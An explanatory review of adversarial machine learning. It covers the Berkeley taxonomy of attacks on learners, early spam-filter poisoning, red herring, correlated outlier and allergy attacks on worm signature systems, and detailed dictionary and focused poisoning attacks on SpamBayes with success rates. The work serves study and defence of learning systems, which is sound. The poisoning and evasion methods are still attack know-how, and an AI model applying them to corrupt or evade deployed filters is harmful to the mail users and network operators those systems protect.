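# Adversarial machine learning: a classification of attacks on learning systems, and models of what an attacker knows and can do

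## Learning from data that an opponent can influence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine learning when some of the data comes from a person who wants the system to fail. Most of the early work concerns computer security. For example, a spam filter learns from email, much of it written by spammers, and an intrusion detector learns from network traffic, some of it sent by intruders. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the field as the design of learning algorithms that withstand such an opponent and the study of what the opponent can and cannot do. They compare security to chess, where a player needs a strategy and must also anticipate the opponent's reply. In most uses of machine learning, such as weather forecasting, what is being predicted does not react to the system that predicts it.

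### Classifiers, features and errors

A classifier is a rule that assigns each item to one of a few classes. Two classifiers recur in the early papers. One is SpamBayes, a free program that sorts the email of one person or a small organisation into spam and legitimate mail, which spam researchers call "ham". The other is an anomaly detector for a backbone network, the high-capacity core that carries traffic between many smaller networks. It looks for abnormal volumes of traffic, such as those of a denial-of-service flood, in which someone sends a target so much traffic that it stops working.

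Both programs first reduce each raw item to a set of measurements, called its features. The set of measurements that a program uses is its feature space. For SpamBayes, an item is a message, and each feature records whether a particular word or other token occurs in it. The number of possible tokens is practically unlimited. For the detector, an item is a slice of time, and each feature is the volume of traffic on one link of the network. Huang and colleagues studied the detector on Abilene, a backbone that linked American universities, where each time slice had 54 features. Designers can choose other features. For example, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) mentions email filters that use the relative frequency of each word, or counts of short character sequences. Whatever features the designer chooses, the program gives the same verdict to two items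 whose features are identical, even if they look different to a person.

An item's label is its true class. By convention, malicious items are labeled 1, or "positive", and benign items 0, or "negative". The learner is the procedure that produces a classifier from a collection of past items, called the training data. In supervised learning every training item has a label, and SpamBayes relies on its user to supply the labels. The network detector's training data has no labels. Its learner finds the pattern that most past traffic follows and produces a rule that flags time slices that depart from that pattern.

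Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the supervised task as an optimisation. Given training items x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, and a family F of candidate rules, the learner picks

f* = the rule f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss function, typically zero when the rule's answer matches the label and positive otherwise. The family F has to be restricted, because if it included every possible rule, the learner could choose a lookup table that reproduces each training label but is useless on new items. Without labels, the problem has the same form, but the loss depends only on the items and the rule.

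A classifier produces a false negative when it passes a harmful item as harmless, for example by letting spam into the inbox or raising no alarm for a flood. It produces a false positive when it flags a harmless item as harmful, for example by sending a customer's order to the spam folder. An opponent may want either kind of error. If users notice the errors, they may abandon the system. Barreno and colleagues point out that the risk can be greater when users do not notice.

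### Why learners retrain, and what that opens up

A spam filter trained only once would soon be out of date, because spammers change their wording. Normal network traffic also changes over time. Operators therefore use online learners, which they retrain continually or at intervals on data that arrives while the system is in use. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues retrained the traffic detector every week on the previous week's traffic.

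Retraining can work very well as a defence. In *So Far, So Good*, Paul Graham (2003) described what happened when spammers began to write "V1agra" for "Viagra". Graham's Bayesian filter, which estimated from past mail how strongly each word indicated spam, gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Legitimate correspondents sometimes wrote the real word but almost never the misspelling, so the disguise made the message easier to catch. Graham conceded that the gap would be smaller for most people, since much of Graham's own mail was about spam. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, John Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published experiments on such filters. In one of them, a 2005 study by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, retraining defeated every attack they tried, even when the opponent had tampered with the retraining data.

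A spam filter learns from spammers' messages, so a spammer who understands this can write messages to influence what it learns. In June 2004 the computer scientist Ed Felten observed on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) that Bayesian filters are "trained by the bad guys". Spammers were already padding their messages with "word salad", strings of innocuous words meant to make spam look legitimate. Felten described how such padding could instead make filters block legitimate mail. A spammer picks a word and scatters it through the padding of many spam messages. Users mark the messages as spam, their filters come to associate the word with spam, and the filters then block legitimate mail that contains it. The summary on Boing Boing (2004) notes that a spammer could also target one person by repeatedly sending them such messages.

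An experiment from the same year suggests that the danger was real. Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming examined their data and found that the filter had become biased towards calling messages spam.

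A spam filter that learns to catch "V1agra" can learn in the same way to treat an innocent word as a sign of spam. More generally, Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that an online learner by definition changes its rule over time, which gives an opponent a chance to influence how it changes, and gradual changes may be hard to detect.

### Two assumptions, and how an opponent breaks them

The optimisation above minimises errors on past data, but the user cares about errors on future data. The link between them is the stationarity assumption, that future data follows the same distribution as the training data. Under this assumption, a rule that does well on a large training set will probably do well later, at least when F is not too rich. A low training error guarantees very little if the assumption fails.

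Barreno and colleagues (in the 2010 paper) give a small example of how an attacker can make future data differ from training data in a way that helps the attack. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends the target a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two. If it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, that set of words is labeled legitimate in the training data but is spam during the sales campaign. The trick works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it would be harder with a pitch full of words that already point strongly to spam.

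Many learning methods also rely on the assumption that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all points are drawn from the same source and no draw affects another. Stationarity relates the training data to later data, whereas the i.i.d. assumption also covers how the training points relate to each other. It justifies counting each training example as a separate piece of evidence.

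Felten's scenario breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a firm's name occurs in ten legitimate messages in a user's training mail and in no spam. A rival of the firm then sends the user 90 spam messages containing the name, so 90 of the 100 messages with the name are now spam. If 90 unconnected senders had sent them, they would be good evidence that the next message with the name is also spam. But all 90 result from one person's decision, so they are no evidence about whether the firm's next invoice is spam. On a network, an opponent can also break independence by watching the volume on a link and adjusting the traffic they add to match, so that each addition depends on data already there.

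Natural drift also violates stationarity, and engineers have long had to deal with it. An opponent is worse because they choose the direction of the change. Huang and colleagues call violations of stationarity the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms. A designer can switch to a learner that assumes less, but strong assumptions often allow a method to learn from little data, so the safer method may need more data.

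### Attack and intrusion

Security researchers commonly use "attack" for any hostile act against a computer. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues limited the term to acts that target a learner, and used "intrusion" for acts that target the computer system the learner protects. An attack may cause the learner to learn the wrong rule, overload it, or extract information about its internal state.

An opponent who plans to flood a target on the backbone network might first spend some weeks sending modest amounts of extra traffic towards it, so that the detector trains on this traffic and becomes less sensitive there. The extra traffic is the attack and the flood is the intrusion. Either can occur alone. The harmless watch message is only an attack, while ordinary spam from a sender who has never thought about filters is only an intrusion. A message that says "V1agra" is both. The distinction matters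 in practice because a defender who searches the training data for harmful items may find none and still have a poisoned learner. Later writers have used the terms less strictly, and Huang and colleagues themselves write of "DoS attacks" where the 2006 usage would require "intrusions".

### How the field began

The earliest work on this problem was theoretical and came from outside security research. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this model, a learner must, with high probability, find a rule with a low error rate, whatever distribution the examples come from. A year later Valiant extended the model to allow errors in the examples. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (presented in 1988, published in full in 1993) developed that extension. In their version, each example the learner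 requests has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state.

Kearns and Li had in mind ordinary sources of error, such as a teacher who is occasionally wrong, an unreliable communication line or a hardware fault. Valiant's model made no assumptions about the distribution of the data, and they did not want to add convenient assumptions about the errors, so they let an all-powerful adversary choose them. They found that, in general, the share of bad examples must stay slightly below the error rate that the user is willing to accept. In their model, chance determines which examples the adversary can corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare this with a variant in which the adversary also chooses which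 examples to corrupt. They find that how the two models compare depends heavily on whether the learner must cope with any distribution or only with a fixed one.

Spam filters faced real opponents, who at first posed little threat. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) catalogued eleven tricks he had found in mail while developing POPFile, a free email classifier. Spammers wrote white text on a white background, hid news stories inside bogus formatting tags, and sliced messages into vertical strips that lined up into words only on the screen. Most of the tricks exploited differences between what a person sees and what a program reads, and a better email parser could defeat many of them. Paul Graham, whose filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam in August 2003, thought spammers were likely to succeed only by rewriting their pitch in neutral language. Spam-sending software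 could not do this for them at the time ("It would take AI to do that"), but language models now can.

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Graham-Cumming, who had previously collected tricks, presented and measured two attacks of his own design. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second put a web bug in each message, a remote image that reports back when the recipient opens the mail. Graham-Cumming used these reports to train a second Bayesian filter on which added words appeared in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that could get spam past the target filter. The attack was hardly practical, and blocking remote images stops it.

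Two years later, people still disagreed about whether anyone could poison a filter, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions followed commercial interest. Two companies that sold non-Bayesian filters said poisoning worked, while the makers of Bayesian filters said it did not. His own new attack, which diluted the filter's statistics with one-word spam messages, needed 341,700 of them to get 101 real spam messages delivered. He concluded in February 2006 that poisoning is real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

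That verdict covered the attacks people had tried so far. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which five Berkeley researchers presented in Taipei the following month, addressed the broader question of which kinds of attack are possible. Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes, suggested defences that they described as speculative, and calculated how much effort an attack requires against one deliberately simple learner. They cited Kearns and Li as the earliest theoretical work they knew of, and Graham-Cumming's feedback attack as one of the practical precedents. The 2010 journal article extended the classification and applied it to SpamBayes.

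*Adversarial Machine Learning* grew out of an invited talk that co-author Doug Tygar gave in 2010 at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security. Huang and colleagues wanted to classify attacks on online learners, model what an attacker can know and what an attacker can do to the data, and explain which features of learning algorithms make them vulnerable. They also covered countermeasures, evasion of a finished classifier, and learning methods that protect the privacy of the people in the training data. Most of the experimental evidence had already been published: the SpamBayes results in 2008, those on the traffic detector in 2009, and those on evasion in 2010. The 2011 paper mainly added a common framework for these results. The framework relies heavily on two case studies that the group had chosen and carried out itself.

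## Three questions that classify an attack

Three questions classify an attack on a learner: what can the attacker influence, what kind of harm does the attack do, and how much does the attacker care which items the learner gets wrong? Barreno and colleagues introduced these three axes in 2006 and called them influence, security violation and specificity. Huang and colleagues kept the names in 2011 and added one more kind of harm.

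### The three axes

An attack is causative if the attacker changes what the learner learns by influencing its training data. It is exploratory if the attacker does not influence training, though they can still send items to the finished classifier and may be able to see how it labels them. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, argued that causative attacks are in one sense more fundamental attacks on learning. Clever inputs can defeat many kinds of software, but only a system that learns from data can learn a wrong rule from an attacker.

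The harm can be a violation of integrity, availability or privacy. In an integrity violation, the classifier lets harmful items through as false negatives. In an availability violation, it makes so many errors that it is effectively unusable. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. The terms come from general computer security, which aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems (Appel, 2025, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*). Security engineers usually say that data has lost its integrity when someone has tampered with it, but in this classification an attack violates integrity only if harmful items get past the classifier. An attacker who tampers with training data so that a filter blocks legitimate mail is therefore violating availability.

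Specificity is a scale that runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one item or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker cares about any item in a broad class. The spammer with the watch pitch is near the targeted end if that pitch is the only one they have. Barreno and colleagues point out in the 2010 paper that the same trick is indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and would be happy to get any of them through.

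Indiscriminate attacks can have two rather different aims. In the 2006 table of attacks, an indiscriminate integrity attacker needs to get at least one intrusion through, while an indiscriminate causative availability attacker needs to cause enough errors to make the learner unusable. Getting any one of a thousand candidates through is easier than getting a particular one through, but causing hundreds of errors is harder than causing one. So we can't say in general whether targeted attacks are harder than indiscriminate ones.

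The 2006 classification had two kinds of influence, two kinds of violation and two ends of the specificity scale, which made eight classes. Adding privacy as a third violation makes twelve. Huang and colleagues did not list the four new classes, but they said that both exploratory and causative attacks can aim at privacy. Specificity also applies to privacy attacks, since an attacker may want one person's record or anyone's.

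### The game between attacker and defender

Huang and colleagues describe an attack as a game with four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses two procedures: A(train) for corrupting the training data, and A(eval) for corrupting the data that the finished classifier will have to label.
3. The defender collects a training set D(train), which now includes the effects of A(train), and applies H to it. The result is a hypothesis, or classifier, f = H(D(train)).
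4. The classifier labels a second set, D(eval), which includes the effects of A(eval). For each item x with true label y, the players compare f(x) with y.

The two procedures are plans rather than fixed batches of data. The attacker chooses A(eval) in step 2 but carries it out after step 3, so it can include sending test items to f and adjusting to the answers. In the 2010 version of the game, Barreno and colleagues let A(eval) depend on both the training data and f, although how much of either the attacker sees varies. For the opponent who wants to flood a target on the backbone network, A(train) is the weeks of extra traffic and A(eval) is the flood.

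The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make. In a causative attack, the attacker chooses both A(train) and A(eval), so the attack can include some evasion as well. The exploratory game is the same game without A(train), so the attacker cannot influence how f is trained.

Security violation and specificity determine the attacker's payoff. In the 2010 version, a function C(x, f(x), y) gives the defender's loss on each item, and these losses are summed over D(eval). Suppose a firm receives 60 legitimate messages and 40 spam messages, and its filter blocks three of the legitimate ones and passes five of the spam. If each relevant error counts as one point, an indiscriminate integrity attacker scores 5. An indiscriminate availability attacker scores 3, or 8 if errors of both kinds count. A targeted availability attacker who wanted to stop a particular invoice scores 1 if it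 is among the three blocked messages and 0 otherwise.

This scoring does not work for privacy. An attacker might learn what someone's mail is about from their filter's labels, even if every label is correct, and step 4 would then count no damage. Scoring such an attack would require measuring what the attacker can infer. Huang and colleagues call privacy violations "qualitatively different" and discuss them separately.

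Barreno generally assumes that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This makes the analysis much easier, but Barreno concedes that real gains and losses rarely balance this way. For example, a spammer may have to disguise a pitch so heavily that few readers respond. The message still annoys its recipients, but the spammer gains very little.

### If the attacker moves first, or does not know H

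The defender moves first in this game, and the attacker may see the move. Suppose a filter can rely on either the wording or the layout of a message, and a spammer can disguise only one of them. The spam gets through if the spammer disguises whichever one the filter relies on. It therefore always gets through if the spammer sees the defender's choice before choosing, and never does if the defender sees the spammer's choice first. If neither sees the other's choice, each does best to pick at random with equal odds, and the spam gets through half the time.

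There is a general rule behind this. In a zero-sum game, write v(H, A) for the defender's loss when algorithm H meets attack A. Then

max over A of [min over H of v(H, A)] ≤ min over H of [max over A of v(H, A)]

The left side is the loss when the attacker moves first, and the right side is the loss when the defender does, so the cautious assumption is that the defender moves first. If an algorithm keeps the loss below some limit against an attacker who knows H, it also does so against one who doesn't, because the second attacker has no attacks that the first lacks. The reverse does not hold, because a defence that depends on the attacker not knowing H may fail as soon as they learn it.

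In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues studied a game in which the defender anticipates the attacker's changes. As Barreno and colleagues describe it, the attacker alters harmful items in the best way to get past the original classifier, unaware that the defender has replaced it. The new classifier allows for the chance that any item it sees is a harmful one altered in this way. But if the attacker alters nothing, the new classifier gets some items wrong that the old one got right. Later researchers looked for equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

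An exploratory attacker who does not know H can partly make up for it by probing f. Unless the system retrains, this is harder for a causative attacker, who has to supply training data before there is any f to probe. Retraining also makes it unclear who moves first, since each side can respond to the other's last move. Barreno and colleagues model this as a repeated game, in which the players add up their costs over many rounds and remember the earlier ones. Barreno's thesis connects the single game with short-term goals, such as getting one false negative, and the repeated game with an attacker who wants to keep getting them.

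### Three attacks on worm detectors

Some attacks from 2006 are good practice for classification. They target systems that automatically write signatures for network worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine. A signature is a pattern that a filter uses to block matching traffic. The system finds signatures by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of harmless traffic.

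*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes attacks on Polygraph, a system for catching polymorphic worms, which change their appearance with every copy. One of Polygraph's learners builds its signature from the byte strings common to all the worm samples it has seen. This usually works, because every copy needs the bytes that exploit the target's vulnerability. In a red herring attack, the worm's author adds decoy strings that the worm does not need. The learner includes them in the signature, so later copies without the decoys escape detection.

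In one version of the attack, each copy contains each of α decoys with probability p. After s samples, the signature contains about αpˢ decoys, namely those that happened to occur in every sample. A new copy escapes unless it has all of them, so the expected share of copies that escape is

1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 decoys and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 52% of new copies after 200 samples. In the other version, every copy carries all the decoys until a signature appears. The attacker then drops one decoy, waits for the next signature, and drops another. Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm with a million vulnerable machines, and assumed that five samples were enough to stop it if it had no decoys. The worm infected 4,990 machines without decoys and 330,000 when it dropped 400 decoys one by one, even though the simulation favored the defender by assuming that new signatures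 reached everyone instantly.

The red herring attack is causative, because the decoys have to get into the training data, and it violates integrity. Every label in the training data can still be correct, since the samples with decoys really are worms, so a causative attack doesn't require mislabeling. The attack also uses both of the attacker's procedures, because later copies have to leave the decoys out. Its specificity is less clear, and Barreno and colleagues list it as both targeted and indiscriminate. It looks targeted if the worm counts as one item, and indiscriminate if each of its thousands of copies counts separately.

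Red herrings do not work against Polygraph's other main type of learner, a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each string by how much more often it occurs in worms than in harmless traffic. The classifier multiplies the weights of the strings in an item and blocks the item if the product exceeds a threshold. Newsome and colleagues devised the correlated outlier attack against this learner. The attacker finds strings that occur together in a small share of harmless requests and puts a random selection of them into each copy of the worm.

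Suppose there are ten such strings, which occur together in 5% of harmless requests, and each copy of the worm has three of them. Each string is then in 30% of worm samples and 5% of harmless requests, so its weight is 6. A harmless request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The worm gets only 6³ from its three strings, so the rest of its content would have to contribute a factor of more than 6⁷, about 280,000, for the worm to score higher than the harmless request. The learner scores the harmless request too high because it treats the ten strings as independent evidence, although they always occur together in harmless traffic.

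Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now also blocks 5% of harmless requests. Barreno and colleagues class this as a causative availability attack. The operator could instead raise the threshold, but then every copy of the worm would get through. Newsome and colleagues expected most sites to prefer the higher threshold. Polygraph sets its threshold to keep the false positive rate on its harmless pool within a chosen limit. A site with a limit of 10% would therefore block that 5% of harmless requests, and a site with a limit of 1% would let the worm in. The same attack violates availability at the first site and integrity at the second.

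Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, turned another such system, Autograph, against legitimate traffic. Autograph looks for machines that behave as if infected, in particular by scanning the network, and then derives blocking rules from the traffic they send. As Huang and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker has a machine scan the network and then send packets that imitate legitimate requests for some resource, so Autograph learns to block the legitimate requests too. This is a causative availability attack, and a targeted one if the attacker has a single resource in mind. Unlike the red herring attack, it relies on a labelling error, because Autograph mistakes the imitation requests for worm traffic.

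### Examples of the twelve classes

Most of the exploratory attacks in the early literature violate integrity. In 2002 Tan and colleagues attacked stide, an intrusion detector that examines short runs of system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. They rewrote known exploits so that every run short enough for stide to examine also occurred in normal use. Fogla and Lee's "polymorphic blending" of 2006 encrypts hostile traffic so that its statistics match those of normal traffic. For privacy, Huang and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim that an attacker can reconstruct almost all of a database if the answers to queries are too accurate.

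| Influence | Violation | Specificity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Extra traffic that makes a network detector less sensitive to a later flood on one route |
| Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Red herring attack on Polygraph |
| Causative | Availability | Targeted | Allergy attack on Autograph |
| Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate | Spam containing a whole dictionary, so that SpamBayes learns to distrust ordinary words |
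| Causative | Privacy | Targeted | An attacker who controls all training records but one tries to infer the last (theoretical) |
| Causative | Privacy | Indiscriminate | None in the early papers; it would be poisoning that makes a learner leak anyone's record |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | Rewritten exploits that stide does not notice |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Polymorphic blending |
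| Exploratory | Availability | Targeted | Spam with a victim's address as the forged sender, so that bounces and angry replies swamp their inbox (hypothetical) |
| Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate | Sponge attacks, inputs that use up a system's computing time |
| Exploratory | Privacy | Targeted | Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data |
| Exploratory | Privacy | Indiscriminate | Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction of a database |

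The exploratory availability examples are the least convincing. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning parts of systems. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it. Their example of the forged sender doesn't exploit anything the filter has learned. It also can't stop one chosen message, so it is targeted only in the sense that the attacker picks the victim. They also suggested sending many emails with images to a filter that analyses images slowly. This resembles the sponge attacks that Appel reports as increasingly common, so attacks in these classes may be becoming more common.

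### What "exploratory" means

The Berkeley papers define exploratory attacks in different ways. The 2006 and 2011 definitions are about discovering information, for example by probing the learner, while the 2010 definition is about exploiting misclassifications. The term has covered both activities from the start, since *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* already included finding an intrusion that the learner does not recognise. Later papers also differ. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses "exploratory" to mean exploiting the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, treat the two meanings as successive phases, in which the attacker first probes the classifier and then exploits what they have learned.

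Appel uses "exploratory" only for passive attacks that extract information, such as model theft and membership inference, and classes evasion with poisoning as "exploitative". Appel's division depends on whether an attack disrupts the system, while the Berkeley group's depends on whether it influences training. A defender who reads that a system resists exploratory attacks therefore needs to know which definition the writer used, because under Appel's the system might have no protection against evasion.

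The most reliable way to apply the Berkeley definition is to ask whether the attacker influences training. The name "exploratory" can mislead, because an exploratory attacker who already has the detector's code and knows what normal traffic looks like can design an evasive intrusion without sending any probes.

The meaning of "targeted" has also shifted. Appel calls an attack targeted if it makes the system do a specific thing, and untargeted if it causes general harm. An attack's place on the Berkeley scale depends on which items the attacker cares about.

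### Whether integrity and availability can be separated

Huang and colleagues define an availability violation in two ways on the same page. Their list of definitions requires so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable. Their explanation after the list mentions only false positives. Suppose an attack makes a spam filter pass nearly all spam but block no legitimate mail. This is plainly an integrity attack, but it also makes the filter useless. It is not an availability violation under the explanation, and it is unclear whether it is one under the list, since all the errors are false negatives.

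The 2010 definition is denial of service, "usually via false positives". This seems the best of the three because it specifies the harm and leaves the means open. Unlike either 2011 definition, it covers an attack that slows a filter to a standstill without causing any wrong labels. The terms are easy to mix up. A teaching text from eCampusOntario defines availability attacks by false positives alone, but its example is spam flooding the legitimate class, which produces false negatives. The same text calls integrity and availability equivalent in binary classification. This is true only in the sense that swapping the names of the two classes turns every false negative into a false positive, because losing an invoice is still a quite different harm from receiving an advertisement.

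The distinction is harder to draw when harm is a matter of degree. Suppose a firm has one spam filter for everyone, and half the staff want a certain newsletter while the other half regard it as spam. An attacker who gets the newsletter blocked causes false positives for the first half and removes false negatives for the second. Whether this is an availability attack depends on whose label counts as the true one. The two named classes can't accommodate this case, although the cost function C could, since it can assign any cost to any outcome. Barreno and colleagues restricted their 2010 analysis to two classes, although SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", and noted that extending the analysis of errors to more classes is not straightforward.

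The axis also classifies an attack only by its immediate harm. A spammer might get a filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. This is an availability violation, even though the spammer's purpose was to get spam delivered, which happens once the filter is off.

### Whether the axes are independent

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that each axis "operates independently", which gave them at least eight classes. This seems logically right for the original eight, since one can describe an attack for every combination. In practice the combinations are far from equally likely, as the shortage of exploratory availability attacks shows. The classes can also overlap. In their survey of earlier work, Barreno and colleagues put Kearns and Li's malicious errors in all four causative classes, because the result limits how well any learner can do, whichever errors the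 adversary prefers.

Even the influence axis is hard to apply to online learners. A spammer who writes "V1agra" only wants to get past today's filter, so the attack is exploratory in intention. If the filter later trains on the message, the spammer has unintentionally influenced the training data, which makes the attack causative in effect. The definitions do not specify whether to classify an attack by intention or by effect. If effect is the test, a system that retrains on everything it receives has no purely exploratory attacks.

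## Inserting a few data points: the spam filter case

The insertion model is the simplest model of how a causative attacker influences the training data. Huang and colleagues define it as unlimited control over a small part of the data and none over the rest. The attacker can add data points, or perhaps replace existing ones. The effort an attack takes is measured by the number of points the attacker has to control, or their share of the training set. The model suits spam filters because a spammer can write any message but can get only a limited number into one person's mail.

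*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) applies this model to SpamBayes. In its scenario, an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate messages, and can choose the text of the attack messages but not their headers. The filter always trains on the attack messages as spam. This label is correct, because the messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger, so checking labels by hand does not stop the attack. The attacker also knows how SpamBayes works, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle that security should not depend on a secret design.

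### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes first gives every word a raw score. Let r(S,w) be the share of the spam in the training data that contains the word w, and r(H,w) the share of the legitimate mail that does. The raw score is

P(w) = r(S,w) / [r(S,w) + r(H,w)]

A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam, 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 if it is equally frequent in both.

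A raw score based on one or two messages is unreliable, so SpamBayes smooths it towards a prior guess x:

f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training messages, spam or legitimate, that contain w, and s is the weight of the guess. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a dissertation that repeats and extends the 2008 experiments, gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1, so each word starts with the equivalent of one neutral message. Without smoothing, a word that had occurred only in legitimate mail would score exactly 0, and a spammer could get any message through by adding that one word.

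To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for merging several independent tests into one. For n words,

S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

where χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If most words score near 1, S is close to 1 and H close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. If strong evidence points both ways, S and H are both small and I is near 0.5.

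SpamBayes uses two thresholds to classify a message by its score. By default, it calls the message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" verdict on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to search through doubtful mail to find it.

### Why rare words are easy to move

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages. One word occurs in two of the legitimate messages and another in half of them, and for simplicity neither occurs in any spam. The attacker now sends messages that contain both words, plus a third word that the filter has never seen. The formulas above give these smoothed scores:

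| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Score before | After 10 attack messages | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Rare | 2 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Common | 2,500 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

A hundred attack messages turn the rare word from mild evidence of legitimate mail into strong evidence of spam, and the first ten cause most of the change. The common word's score hardly changes, and it would take 5,000 attack messages to raise it to 0.5.

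If 20 words count in a legitimate message, 16 like the rare word and four like the common one, its score before the attack is practically 0. After 100 attack messages that contain all these words, S is 0.94 and H is practically 0, so the score I is 0.97 and the message goes to the spam folder. With ten words of each kind, the score after the attack is about 0.5 because the evidence conflicts, and the filter labels the message "unsure".

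Huang and colleagues explain that rare words matter because the next message will probably contain several of them, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its popularity rank. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed this law exactly, the 90,000 least common words would make up 19% of all text. SpamBayes's rules give rare words more influence by excluding neutral words, including the most common ones, such as "the", which occur about equally in spam and legitimate mail.

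The attacker also benefits because SpamBayes treats words as independent. A single message can contain any number of different words, and it counts in full as evidence about each of them. The attacker gains nothing by repeating a word, since SpamBayes records only whether the word occurs in a message.

### Dictionary attacks

An attacker who does not know what mail the victim will receive can include as many words as possible in the attack message. Adding a word to the message does not change the scores of the other words, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of any message that contains it. The optimal attack message therefore contains every possible word. Nobody could send such a message, but Nelson and colleagues simulated it and approximated it with word lists. One was the English dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. Another consisted of the most frequent words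 in postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

They tested the attacks on a public collection of mail based on the archive of the energy company Enron, with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the large Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson's dissertation puts this at 37% and gives figures for the other attacks:

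| Attack | Words in each message | Legitimate mail misclassified at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (simulated) | All | 96% |
| Usenet, large list | 90,000 | 37% |
| Usenet, small list | 25,000 | 19% |
| Aspell | 98,568 | 18% |

The differences come from how well each list matches the victim's vocabulary. Email contains slang and misspellings that also appear in Usenet postings but not in a dictionary. About 26,600 words from the large Usenet list occur in the test collection, compared with 16,100 from the Aspell list. The small Usenet list does as much damage as Aspell with about a quarter of the words, so an attacker who knows the vocabulary better can send much shorter messages. The rest of the gap up to 96% presumably comes from names, addresses and other strings that no general list contains.

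There is some evidence that spammers had the same idea. Nelson reproduces several real messages that consist mostly of unusual words and contain no sales pitch, and calls them suspiciously similar to these attacks.

### Focused attacks

A focused attack targets one legitimate message that the victim has not yet received, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words, perhaps the competitor's name and products, and sends spam that contains them. This differs from a dictionary attack only in that the attacker knows more about the message. Nelson and colleagues represent this knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the next message. The best attack uses the whole dictionary if every word is equally likely, but needs only the message's own words if the attacker knows them exactly.

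In the 2008 experiments, the inbox held 5,000 messages and the attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. There were 20 targets. With a 30% chance of guessing each word, 300 attack messages changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. With a 50% chance, 100 attack messages got 32% of them misclassified. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but they are 6% of 5,000.)

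Nelson later repeated the attack with 10,000 training messages and found it much stronger. When the attacker knew half the words of each target, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter misclassify over 90% of the targets. The 200 trials still used only 20 different messages, each tried with ten training sets, and excluded targets of 100 tokens or fewer. Long messages give the attacker more rare words to work on, so the success rate for ordinary mail may well be lower. Huang and colleagues plot 200 focused attacks on an inbox of 5,000, which matches neither experiment as originally described.

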